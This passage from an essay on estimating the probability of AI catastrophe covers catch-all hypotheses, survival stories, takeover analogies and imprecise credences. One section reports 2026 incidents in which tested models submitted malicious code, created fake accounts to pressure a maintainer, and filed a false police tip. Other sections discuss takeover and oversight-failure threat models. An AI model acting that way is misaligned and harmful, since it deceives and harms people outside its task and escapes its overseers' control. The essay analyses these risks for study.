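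Spelling A out can therefore raise its support, and judging each part separately can raise it further. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 5 and "no AI catastrophe" has 95, so the judged probability is 5 percent. Someone then divides catastrophe into three routes and separately gives each a support of 3. Catastrophe now has a support of 9 out of 104, or 8.7 percent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If she divided the safe futures just as thoroughly and their support also rose by a factor of 1.8, the probability would return to 5 percent.

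*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports this pattern among doctors. 59 hospital physicians read a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50 percent on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

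In a second experiment, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every case, but the average probabilities added up to 164 percent. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or not, medical students' judgments added up to 99 percent. So the excess came from leaving the alternatives unspecified, rather than from a general habit of favoring whichever outcome one is asked about.

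The fault trees and the doctors' estimates both suggest that people give too little weight to whatever is left unspecified. When a list covers only AI disasters, the unspecified part includes the unlisted disasters and nearly all of the good futures. Neglecting the unlisted disasters makes the total risk estimate too low, while neglecting the good futures makes it too high. A survey that asks for the probability of each disaster separately and adds up the answers is especially prone to neglecting the good futures. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and an analyst could do the same by describing as many safe futures as catastrophic ones. She couldn't apply a standard discount, because Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report judgments that add up to too little as well as too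 much.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a complete list can rest on bad reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when an argument implies a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be far larger than the probability it yields. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

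P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

For example, the lower end of the 1982 estimate for the Shuttle was 1 in 10,000. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the reasoning behind the estimate was flawed. If it was, one might use the general failure rate of rockets, about 7 percent, as a rough stand-in for the risk to the crew.

0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.0071

That is about 1 in 140, or 70 times the original estimate. It is much closer to the 1 in 12 that analysts later calculated, though still well below it. Nearly all of this figure comes from the second term, so an argument that put the risk at 1 in a billion would have given almost the same answer.

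An analyst's credence in a disaster can't be lower than the chance that her argument against it is flawed times the probability of the disaster if it is. Suppose she would give AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance without the argument. To lower that to one in a million, she must be at least 99.99 percent sure that the argument is sound. Physicists' calculations are sometimes much less reliable than that, even when the theory behind them is well tested. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert. The analyst can justify a lower estimate by finding a second argument that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first.

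The floor may still be below 1 percent. For example, a sceptic might have an argument that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 percent, but think the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. If the sceptic would put the probability at 5 percent without the argument, the combined estimate is 0.51 percent. The formula has the same structure as Ngo's adjustment for gaps in a model, and it also doesn't specify how likely catastrophe is if the argument fails.

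Rocket engineers can use the launch record to estimate the risk missing from their calculations. Cross and Vesely combine the calculated risk of a mature vehicle with the early failure rate. The more experience engineers have with the vehicle's parts, the less weight the early rate gets. If the calculated risk is 1 percent and the early rate is 13.4 percent with a weight of 0.12, the combined risk is 2.5 percent. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no early failure rate to use.

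### Applying the multiplier to AI

NASA's margins would be convenient for an AI analyst because she could multiply her listed risk by the ratio to get the omitted risk, without estimating P(R) and P(C given R) separately. AI development also resembles the lower rows of the table, since it involves new technology and companies racing one another. With a ratio of 4, her listed 6 percent would become a total of 30 percent, and the sceptic's 0.2 percent would become 1 percent, the minimum that counts as nonnegligible.

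The first difficulty is choosing a number to multiply. Benjamin and colleagues intend their ratios only for a full risk assessment whose results agree with the record of similar systems, and they exclude any analysis that knowingly neglects important sources of risk. The analyst's 6 percent and the sceptic's 0.2 percent are only judgments about a few scenarios. Each could be too high because the scenarios are vivid, or too low by far more than a factor of five, as the 1982 Shuttle estimate was. Multiplying the expert panel's 5 percent instead would count the unlisted routes twice. The multiplier also fails for large probabilities, since it would turn a pessimist's listed risk of 25 percent into a total of 125 percent.

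The second difficulty is that the ratios come from failures that people survived and studied. Engineers saw 251 of the 3,665 launches fail, fixed the causes and then measured how much safer the rockets became. People can't add an AI catastrophe to a record like this or to a Good–Turing sample.

Smaller failures might provide some of the missing information. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend investigating every anomaly, including those that don't look like near misses, because many faults cause harmless surprises before they cause an accident. O-ring damage and foam strikes had both occurred on Shuttle flights before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. AI developers and evaluators can also investigate the surprises they encounter and check whether each one was on the lists written beforehand.

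### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The incident belonged to a known category of risk, since AI with conflicting goals was already a common heading in Slattery and colleagues' catalogue. The method also had a human precedent. In 2024 someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after accounts that investigators suspect were fake had pressed its maintainer to share control. A scenario writer who knew that case could have described the incident in advance by replacing the human attacker with an AI.

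The second incident was harder to foresee in detail. Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a different Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as *Fortune* reported in October. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). False information and unreliable systems are familiar headings on risk lists, but only an unusually specific list would have included a made-up murder tip.

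Both incidents fit the existing categories, so neither is evidence that the categories are incomplete. The fit only mildly supports the categories, because they are broad and because people may be slower to notice or report incidents that fit no heading. The developers seem to have underrated how easily a model under test could reach people outside the test. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In NASA's terms this looks like an underappreciated risk, as the O-rings and the foam were, and it gives an analyst more reason to reconsider the probabilities on her list than to enlarge R.

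The institute also replayed its scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Evaluators can repeat a test like that until they have a reliable rate for one kind of misbehavior. To turn that rate into a probability of AI catastrophe, they would need to estimate how often such behavior would escape correction and how often it would then end in extinction or a permanent loss of control.

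## Estimating the outcome without knowing the route

NASA's margins start from a calculated risk, but an AI analyst has no calculated risk she can trust. She could instead estimate P(C) directly, then subtract the probability of the specified scenarios to get the residual credence. Published figures for "doom" are direct estimates, but Hinton called them wild guesses. To be better than a wild guess, a direct estimate needs an argument that catastrophe is likely by some route.

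### The chess analogy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between people and a superintelligent AI to a game of chess. Someone watching an amateur play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that Stockfish will win, even though she would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI far more intelligent than people, so our inability to describe how it would beat us is no reason to think it wouldn't.

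Chess players can even put a number on the prediction. Elo ratings, which players earn from their results, turn a gap of d points into an expected score for the stronger side, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chess program AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 points. The best human players are rated about 2,850. From the difference, d = 650, we can calculate that AlphaZero's expected score against them is 97.7 percent, without predicting any moves.

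Forecasting the winner of a chess game without knowing the moves still takes a lot of other knowledge. The forecaster knows that both sides follow the same rules, that they start with the same pieces, and that each is trying to checkmate the other, so they can't both succeed. She also has a measurement of the gap in their skill, based on many games. Critics think all of this is missing for AI.

In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations. The forum post points out that AlphaZero is superhuman only in even contests, and it values a pawn at about 200 rating points. If each missing pawn lowered AlphaZero's rating by that much, starting three pawns down would erase nearly all of its advantage over the best human. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal recalls playing against a much stronger father, who started without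 his queen to make the games fair. Titotal could then win some of them, though the father still won plenty. Nobody knows how many rating points people's initial advantage over AI would be worth, and they may hand over much of it before any conflict begins.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the relevant contest is between an AI that makes long-term plans and people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI-run firm would have an overwhelming advantage, because markets and societies are chaotic, and beyond some horizon even the best analyst can't predict them better than a rule of thumb. They cite Swedish army tests in which men who later ran large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors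 about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Those scores cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a much larger gap in ability. Writing in 2022, Barak and Edelman also expected the vast majority of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. That expectation looks less secure now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own.

The AI's aim is uncertain too. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* points out that nation states have goals that conflict with many people's, but nobody concludes from this alone that states will destroy humanity. Power is useful for almost any goal, but a parent who needs some money and influence to look after his children doesn't always gain by pursuing more. Svarc argues that predicting destruction requires the stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if that meant destroying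 humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, the philosophers he is criticizing, reply that states deter one another because they are comparably powerful, while people and a superintelligent AI may not be. This is a good reason to expect people to lose a conflict with such an AI, but it doesn't explain why the AI would start one.

Nobody has measured the gap in skill, because the stronger player doesn't exist yet. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But a future AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, describes drawn chess positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning, yet Stockfish still easily beats human opponents.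 Its blind spots rarely decide a game. We don't know which weaknesses would decide a conflict between AI and people.

An analyst can include these doubts by splitting the risk into factors:

P(AI takes over by conflict) = P(someone builds a far more capable AI) × P(its aims conflict with ours, given that) × P(it wins, given both)

The chess analogy supports a high value only for the last factor. If she sets that at 0.95 and the others at 0.5 and 0.4, the risk is 19 percent. If the takeovers she has described total 3 percent, the other 16 points belong to takeovers she hasn't described. A sceptic who accepts 0.95 for the last factor but gives the first two 0.1 and 0.05 gets a total of just under 0.5 percent. The method can therefore produce a residual credence without estimating P(R) or P(C given R), but most of the disagreement is about factors that the chess analogy doesn't help estimate.

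### RAND's three routes

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank RAND, examines nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change as separate routes by which AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples along each route. The team considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

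The team thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens are more dangerous. One that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A pathogen would have to kill 99.99995 percent of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. The team still thinks that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

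Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team found two routes that are possible in principle but would be immensely difficult in practice. This doesn't show that other routes to extinction are equally difficult. For those, the study's most useful idea is the reason behind its hypothesis. People are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet, and any method of extinction has to overcome this, including methods nobody has thought of. Like the chess analogy, this is an argument about the outcome, but it supports the opposite conclusion. RAND's own findings weaken it, because two of the three methods could in principle reach everyone.

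Vermeer also identifies four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. If every route required all four, the risk of extinction by AI could be no higher than the chance that an AI would meet them all. If each had a 30 percent chance, given the ones before it, that limit would be 0.8 percent. But the team derived these requirements from deliberate attacks, and an AI that ruined the atmosphere as a side effect of another project would not need extinction as an objective.

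In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three methods. A commenter replies that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asks for an example that RAND missed. If the chess analogy holds, the lack of an example shouldn't reassure anyone. But without an example, the Observatory's objection relies on that analogy, whose conditions may not hold.

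The Observatory's better argument is that loss of control requires far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. (A German army had already invaded, and the Dutch were free again five years later, so this is an example of a conquest with few deaths, but not a permanent one.) Gradual disempowerment needn't involve an attack at all. RAND's findings therefore put no limit on AI catastrophe, since that includes a permanent loss of control.

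### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four "survival stories", ways in which humanity avoids destruction over the next few thousand years. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. They argue that these stories, like particular disaster scenarios, are speculative.

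| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity | Progress is rapid, and AI can speed up AI research |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make AI that powerful | Developers are in a race, and the ban has to hold everywhere |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity doesn't serve their goals | AI and people compete for resources and control |
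| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity | Small chances of failure accumulate |

The chance that oversight fails depends heavily on the time horizon. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing within a century and a 63 percent chance within a thousand years.

On this model, AI destroys humanity only if every story fails. Let F₁ to F₄ be the failures of the four stories, in the order of the table. Then

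P(destruction) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₁ and F₂) × P(F₄ given F₁, F₂ and F₃)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing as many as four biased coins, one after another, where the first head saves humanity. Each factor is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so the formula doesn't require the stories to be independent. For example, the analyst has to estimate how likely oversight is to work if nobody has stopped powerful AI and its goals conflict with ours.

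If each story has a 0.5 chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 0.9 chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. An optimist who gives each a 0.1 chance gets 0.01 percent, so a ninefold disagreement about every story becomes a 6,561-fold disagreement about the total. Someone who puts the chances of success at 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. For a pessimist who puts each chance of success between 5 and 25 percent, the risk is between 32 and 81 percent. (Cappelen and colleagues print 24 percent for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.)

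"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent, because a much lower estimate requires great confidence in particular survival stories. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. An analyst who puts the risk below 5 percent must then give alignment and oversight together more than a 75 percent chance of success in the remaining cases. An estimate below 1 percent requires more than 95 percent.

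This is a fair challenge to a sceptic who has criticized every disaster scenario without saying what would prevent one. It doesn't show that the risk this century is more than negligible, because the model covers a much longer period. A risk of 6.25 percent spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 0.2 percent per century. Much of the danger may well fall in this century, but the analyst would need a separate argument about timing to show that.

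### Ways to survive that nobody listed

The formula also assumes that humanity has no other way to survive. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that this makes the product too high. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them at odds with human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in this world even though nobody has halted AI progress, the systems' goals don't protect people, and people don't restrain the systems. Similarly, humanity has survived its own worst members because they have never been powerful enough to kill everyone else.

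Suppose this fifth story has a 0.5 chance of failing if the other four fail. That halves the risk, whatever it was before.

| Chance that each of the four stories fails | Risk with four stories | Risk with the fifth added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 32.8% |

Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility and counted it as a special case of oversight, along with aliens who intervene to save us. Dung answers that broadening a heading doesn't help if the analyst wasn't thinking of the extra cases when she estimated its probability. He also rejects adding a story called "everything else", because he thinks nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains. De Canson's wrapped book suggests this is too strict, since evidence can bear on a catch-all whose contents are unknown. But an analyst would still have to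 say what evidence she has about unlisted escapes.

In their published replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept the fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. If you estimate whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the reasons he might stay away, because most of us have known many people to miss parties. Nobody has watched a civilization survive superintelligent AI, so we can't compare the four stories with the ways civilizations usually survive. Even the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment, who had years of experience with cars, gave too little weight to the missing branches.

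Vredenburgh, another commentator on the paper, gives a reason the product could be too low. A financial crisis can follow years in which banks become more fragile, even if no single bank is powerful enough to cause it. Similarly, widespread use of fairly weak AI could make institutions so fragile that a shock destroys them, even though AI had reached a technical plateau. Suppose each of the four stories has a 0.5 chance of failing, and 2 percent of the futures in which at least one succeeds still end in destruction. The risk of destruction then rises from 6.25 to 8.1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI capable of destroying humanity slowly wouldn't count as having plateaued. That definition preserves the upper bound, but the analyst then has to give technical plateau a lower chance of success.

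### Dependence between the stories

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a draft of the paper, argues that even someone with no information should put the risk above 6.25 percent, because some safeguards depend on others. Handwashing protects people from Covid whether or not the government has closed the borders, but some methods of oversight, such as using aligned AI systems to watch over other AI systems, work only if alignment does.

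He starts by giving oversight a 50 percent chance and, by the principle of indifference, splits this equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the second 25 percent remains, so oversight has a 75 percent chance of failing:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent

That is a 50 percent increase from 6.25 percent, though Grossi calls it roughly 33 percent. He then adds methods of oversight that depend on a successful ban. If there are three equally likely kinds of method and only one can still work after the earlier failures, oversight has an 83 percent chance of failing and the total rises to 10.4 percent.

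Grossi is right that an analyst has to consider what the earlier failures imply when choosing the last factor. But because he gives each kind of oversight equal weight, his numbers depend on how he divides oversight into kinds. Someone who listed three kinds that need neither aligned AI nor a ban, and one that needs aligned AI, would get 7.8 percent by the same reasoning. An analyst who had already allowed for the failure of alignment when she chose 0.5 would not need to correct it.

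The published replies by Cappelen and colleagues answer four commentaries other than Grossi's, but one of their points bears on his. Researchers are working on ways for weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. If developers failed to align the most powerful systems but had aligned a weaker one, the weaker system might still help people detect the danger, so oversight that uses AI would have some chance of working.

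Grossi also argues that nobody can assign a probability to the catch-all for unlisted survival stories. Forecasters have a poor record even with technologies that already exist. Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for one in telephony. If the catch-all has a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk falls to 3.1 percent. If an analyst then finds that the catch-all contains four stories, and gives each a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that we can't give the risk a number or even a range, only a value that depends on the catch-all.

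The drop to 0.39 percent comes from applying indifference a second time. An analyst who had already given the catch-all a 0.5 chance of failing could keep that figure by giving each of the four new stories a 0.84 chance of failing, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Describing what was in the catch-all needn't change the total, any more than describing gradual disempowerment did. Grossi's objection to the first 0.5 still stands, because nothing in the model supports that number. But his conclusion about ranges goes too far. If the four original estimates are right and destruction requires all four of the original stories to fail, the risk is between zero and 6.25 percent whatever the catch-all contains.

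Grossi's last concern is that attempts to survive can interfere with one another. Suppose governments try to ban powerful AI and cut off the field's funding, but AI systems slowly improve themselves anyway. People would then have to oversee a powerful AI with outdated methods. The AI might also learn that people had tried to prevent its existence and see them as a threat. Grossi thinks the model leaves this out, but an analyst can include it by considering failed bans separately from cases in which nobody tried a ban. If the two are equally likely, and oversight fails 70 percent of the time after a failed ban and 50 percent otherwise, the average chance that oversight fails is 60 percent. The total rises from 6.25 to 7.5 percent.

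### Lists of disasters and lists of escapes

Dung observes that incomplete lists bias the two methods in opposite directions. Adding up the probabilities of known disaster scenarios underestimates the risk because some scenarios will be missing, while multiplying the probabilities that each known way of avoiding disaster will fail overestimates it because there will be other ways to avoid disaster.

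In the analyst's original table, the listed scenarios account for 6 percentage points of catastrophe and 64 of safety, and R holds the other 30. If she counts only the listed disasters, she sets P(C given R) to 0 and gets a risk of 6 percent. If she counts everything except the listed safe futures as catastrophic, she sets it to 1 and gets 36 percent. The difference between the two figures is P(R). Her own value of 5 percent for P(C given R) puts the total at 7.5 percent, near the bottom of the range.

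Dung recommends using both methods and adding more concrete scenarios to each list, which would narrow the range. The two figures are bounds only if the estimates behind them are right, and vivid descriptions can make both disasters and escapes seem more likely than they are. He suggests checking whether the bounds contradict each other. For example, an analyst might put the total probability of her listed routes to extinction at 10 percent this century, and give each of the four survival stories a 0.5 chance of failing over the next few thousand years. Her lower bound would then be 10 percent and her upper bound 6.25 percent, so at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

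## Imprecise probability

From the lists of disasters and escapes, the analyst could only narrow the total to between 6 and 36 percent, because nothing she knew favored one value of P(C given R). She could report that whole range as her belief. Theories of imprecise probability allow this, but on the standard view it would be a mistake, since a rational person has a single credence in every proposition she considers.

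### Sets of credences

Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs by a credal set, a set of probability functions that she uses together when her evidence doesn't justify choosing one. She updates each function by Bayes's rule. An event's lower probability is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest.

Suppose the analyst keeps 6 percent for listed catastrophes and 30 percent for R, and her set contains one probability function for each value of P(C given R) from 1 to 20 percent. Her total then ranges from 6.3 to 12 percent. A sceptic who treats R the same way but assigns 0.2 percent to listed catastrophes gets a total between 0.5 and 6.2 percent.

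In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder adopts the usual reading of such sets, on which a claim about someone's belief is determinately true only if every function in the set agrees. The analyst's total is therefore determinately above the 1 percent line, while the sceptic's is neither determinately above nor determinately below it. The residual credence, from 0.3 to 6 percent, is indeterminate for both.

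The two ends of a range omit some of the information in the set of probability functions. Suppose the analyst is also unsure of P(R), which could be between 20 and 50 percent, and that her listed scenarios divide the remaining probability in their original proportions. The listed risk then goes up to 6.9 percent and the residual credence up to 10 percent. These maximums add up to 16.9 percent, but no function in the set gives that total, because the listed risk is greatest when P(R) is low and the residual credence is greatest when P(R) is high. The largest total is 14.3 percent. To find the range of the total, she has to calculate it for each function in the set and then take the lowest and highest results.

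### Why evidence might not support one number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks what credence one should have that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, and why an answer of 0.75 would be better than 0.75001. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the evidence in such cases doesn't support that much precision, so greater intelligence or computing power wouldn't help anyone justify the last digit.

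Vallinder explains Joyce's view with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white ones, so the credence that a random draw will be black should be 0.5. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. Nobody has said anything about the colours in the third. Under the principle of indifference, the credence for the third urn would depend on how one partitions the possibilities. Joyce argues that even if someone found the right partition, assigning a precise credence would mean treating the third urn as though one knew as much about it as about the first.

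Sparse evidence doesn't always call for a range of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) notes that we know very little about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence close to 50 percent is clearly right. He contrasts this with a case where a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, or even which facts are relevant.

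P(C given R) looks more like the stranger's bag example than the births example. If so, Joyce's argument counts against reporting 5 percent, and equally against reporting 0.01 percent or calling extinction a distant possibility, as Cowen did. But the argument doesn't determine the ends of the range. An analyst who can't defend 5 percent may find it just as hard to defend 20 percent as the upper end.

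### Marbles of unknown colours

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to obtain a range of probabilities from data. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) explains it with Walley's example of drawing marbles from a closed bag. The first six are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the question is how likely the next is to be red.

A Dirichlet prior works like a stock of imaginary draws that one adds to the real ones. Laplace's rule, for instance, adds one for each colour. Walley fixes only the size of the stock, s, and lets the credal set contain every way of dividing it among the colours. If red has turned up n_red times in n draws, the lower probability comes from giving red none of the imaginary draws and the upper from giving it all of them:

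lower probability of red = n_red / (n + s)

upper probability of red = (n_red + s) / (n + s)

Walley suggests setting s at 1 or 2. With s = 2, the six draws give red a range from 1/8 to 3/8. The range is from 0 to 1 before the first draw and is half as wide after s draws.

The model avoids the main fault of equal weighting, which is that the answer depends on how the colours are listed. Red gets the same range of probabilities whether the other marbles count as one category or as ten.

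In Walley's model, a colour that hasn't appeared has a count of zero, so its probability range starts at zero. For the naturalist's sample of 60 animals, s = 2 gives an unseen kind a range from 0 to 2/62, or about 3.2 percent. The upper end has the same form as the modern version of De Morgan's rule, with s in place of the weight on the black ball. Setting s = 1 makes the upper end 1/61, which is De Morgan's single answer when no kinds are known in advance.

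That range excludes the Good–Turing estimate of 10 percent for the same sample. Its upper end would reach that estimate only if s were about 6.7. Like the modern version of De Morgan's rule, the formula does not depend on how many kinds have appeared.

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that does respond to the number of kinds. They picture a wheel on which each kind occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. The 60 draws are 60 lines that cut the wheel into 60 slices, and the next draw is equally likely to land in any slice. Lines for the same kind lie side by side, so any slice between two of them belongs to that kind. With 20 kinds, this accounts for 40 slices. The other 20 lie between lines for different kinds, and each may belong to a neighbouring kind or to one that nobody has seen. The range for an unseen kind is therefore

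0 to k/n = 0 to 20/60

where k is the number of kinds seen. The general formula for the upper probability gives the same result when the event contains no kind already seen.

| Sample of 60 draws | Walley's model, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, seen 60 times | 0–3.2% | 0–1.7% | 0% |
| 20 kinds, six of them seen once | 0–3.2% | 0–33% | 10% |
| 60 kinds, each seen once | 0–3.2% | 0–100% | 100% |

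Coolen and Augustin also distinguish between observing some kind nobody has seen and observing a particular new kind named in advance. A named kind can fill at most one of the slices, so its upper probability is 1/60 regardless of how many kinds have appeared. Walley's model gives both events the same range. AI risk analysts need the distinction because they may think any one new scenario is improbable but R as a whole is quite likely.

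The drawback is that the range again depends on the categories used. Suppose three draws are yellow, blue and white, and someone asks whether the next will be red or yellow. If all three colours are recorded separately, the range is from 0 to 1. If the record says only "one yellow, two other", the range is from 0 to 2/3, because the slice between the two "other" lines now has to belong to "other". Coolen and Augustin defend this dependence, arguing that the same data must support more distinctions when the record is more detailed. Sorting AI risks into 24 subdomains would therefore give different ranges from sorting them into 1,725 entries.

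Both models set the lower probability of an unseen kind at zero, whatever the sample, so they could give an upper bound on P(R) but could not establish that it is at least 1 percent. They also need a sample of futures, which nobody has.

### When evidence changes nothing

Walley's model can learn because s limits how much weight its priors can carry against new evidence. Joyce's argument sets no such limit. If the credal set should contain every function compatible with the evidence, then someone who knows nothing about a coin must include every prior over its bias.

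Suppose 1,000 flips then produce 500 heads, which would lead most people to conclude that the coin is close to fair. One prior in the set is equivalent to having already seen 10,000 heads and 667 tails, so it still gives the next flip a 90 percent chance of heads. Other priors give 99 percent or 1 percent. The range for heads therefore stays at 0 to 1 despite the flips, a problem called belief inertia.

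Joyce considers, but doesn't endorse, excluding functions that start out almost certain of heads or tails. Vallinder proves that this wouldn't work. Suppose every function has to start between 10 and 90 percent. A prior that starts at 89.9 percent with the weight of 43,000 imaginary flips is still at 89 percent after the thousand real ones. For any value inside the starting range, some permitted prior will end there, so the range never narrows. Vallinder suggests keeping only priors in which neither imaginary count is more than m times the other, but this also restricts only where a prior starts, so the same proof applies. Capping the total weight does narrow the range. With s = 2, the thousand flips leave a range from 49.9 to 50.1 percent.

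Even the cap can fail when people misrecord what they see. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, add a small chance that an observer records a red marble as blue, or any colour as any other. However small that chance is, the probability range for the next marble's colour then stays at 0 to 1 after any number of draws. This happens because Walley's set includes priors that give nearly all their probability to every marble being red, and someone who held one would attribute each blue marble to a recording mistake. The same problem could affect AI scenarios, most of which are harder to classify than marbles.

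The catch-all has this problem if the analyst's set includes every value of P(C given R) between 0 and 1. Suppose she observes something ten times as likely if unlisted futures are catastrophic as if they are benign. The function that assigned 50 percent now assigns 91 percent, the one at 9 percent moves to 50, and the one at 91 moves to 99. Every function now gives catastrophe a higher probability, but the set still includes every value between 0 and 1.

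If she had started with 1 to 20 percent, evidence ten times as likely under benign futures would have moved the range to 0.1 to 2.4 percent. Evidence can therefore update a bounded set, provided she knows the likelihoods. When she doesn't, evidence may widen the range, as the food inspector's five positive tests did for her catch-all. If the set contained one prior for each reasonable programming language, the gap between the priors' odds would also persist.

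Joyce accepts inertia for the unknown coin because he thinks someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how flips should change her mind. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning applies to almost everything. Before a person has any evidence, nearly every credence function is compatible with what she knows, so on Joyce's view her range for any contingent proposition has to start at 0 to 1 and stay there unless her evidence logically settles the matter. Few people would accept this for the proposition that the next raven will be black.

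Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, maintains that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and Walley's model with perfect observation shows that it needn't be. The objection applies to the requirement that the set include every credence function the evidence doesn't exclude. Vallinder sees two promising solutions: admit that the choice of starting set is largely a matter of judgment, or weight the functions differently, so that evidence can favor some over others even when the range stays the same. On either approach, an analyst who reports 1 to 20 percent for P(C given R) must defend those two numbers, much as she would have had to defend 5 percent.

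### Two bets

Elga objects to imprecise credences because of how people would act on them. He imagines offering someone two bets, one straight after the other, on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

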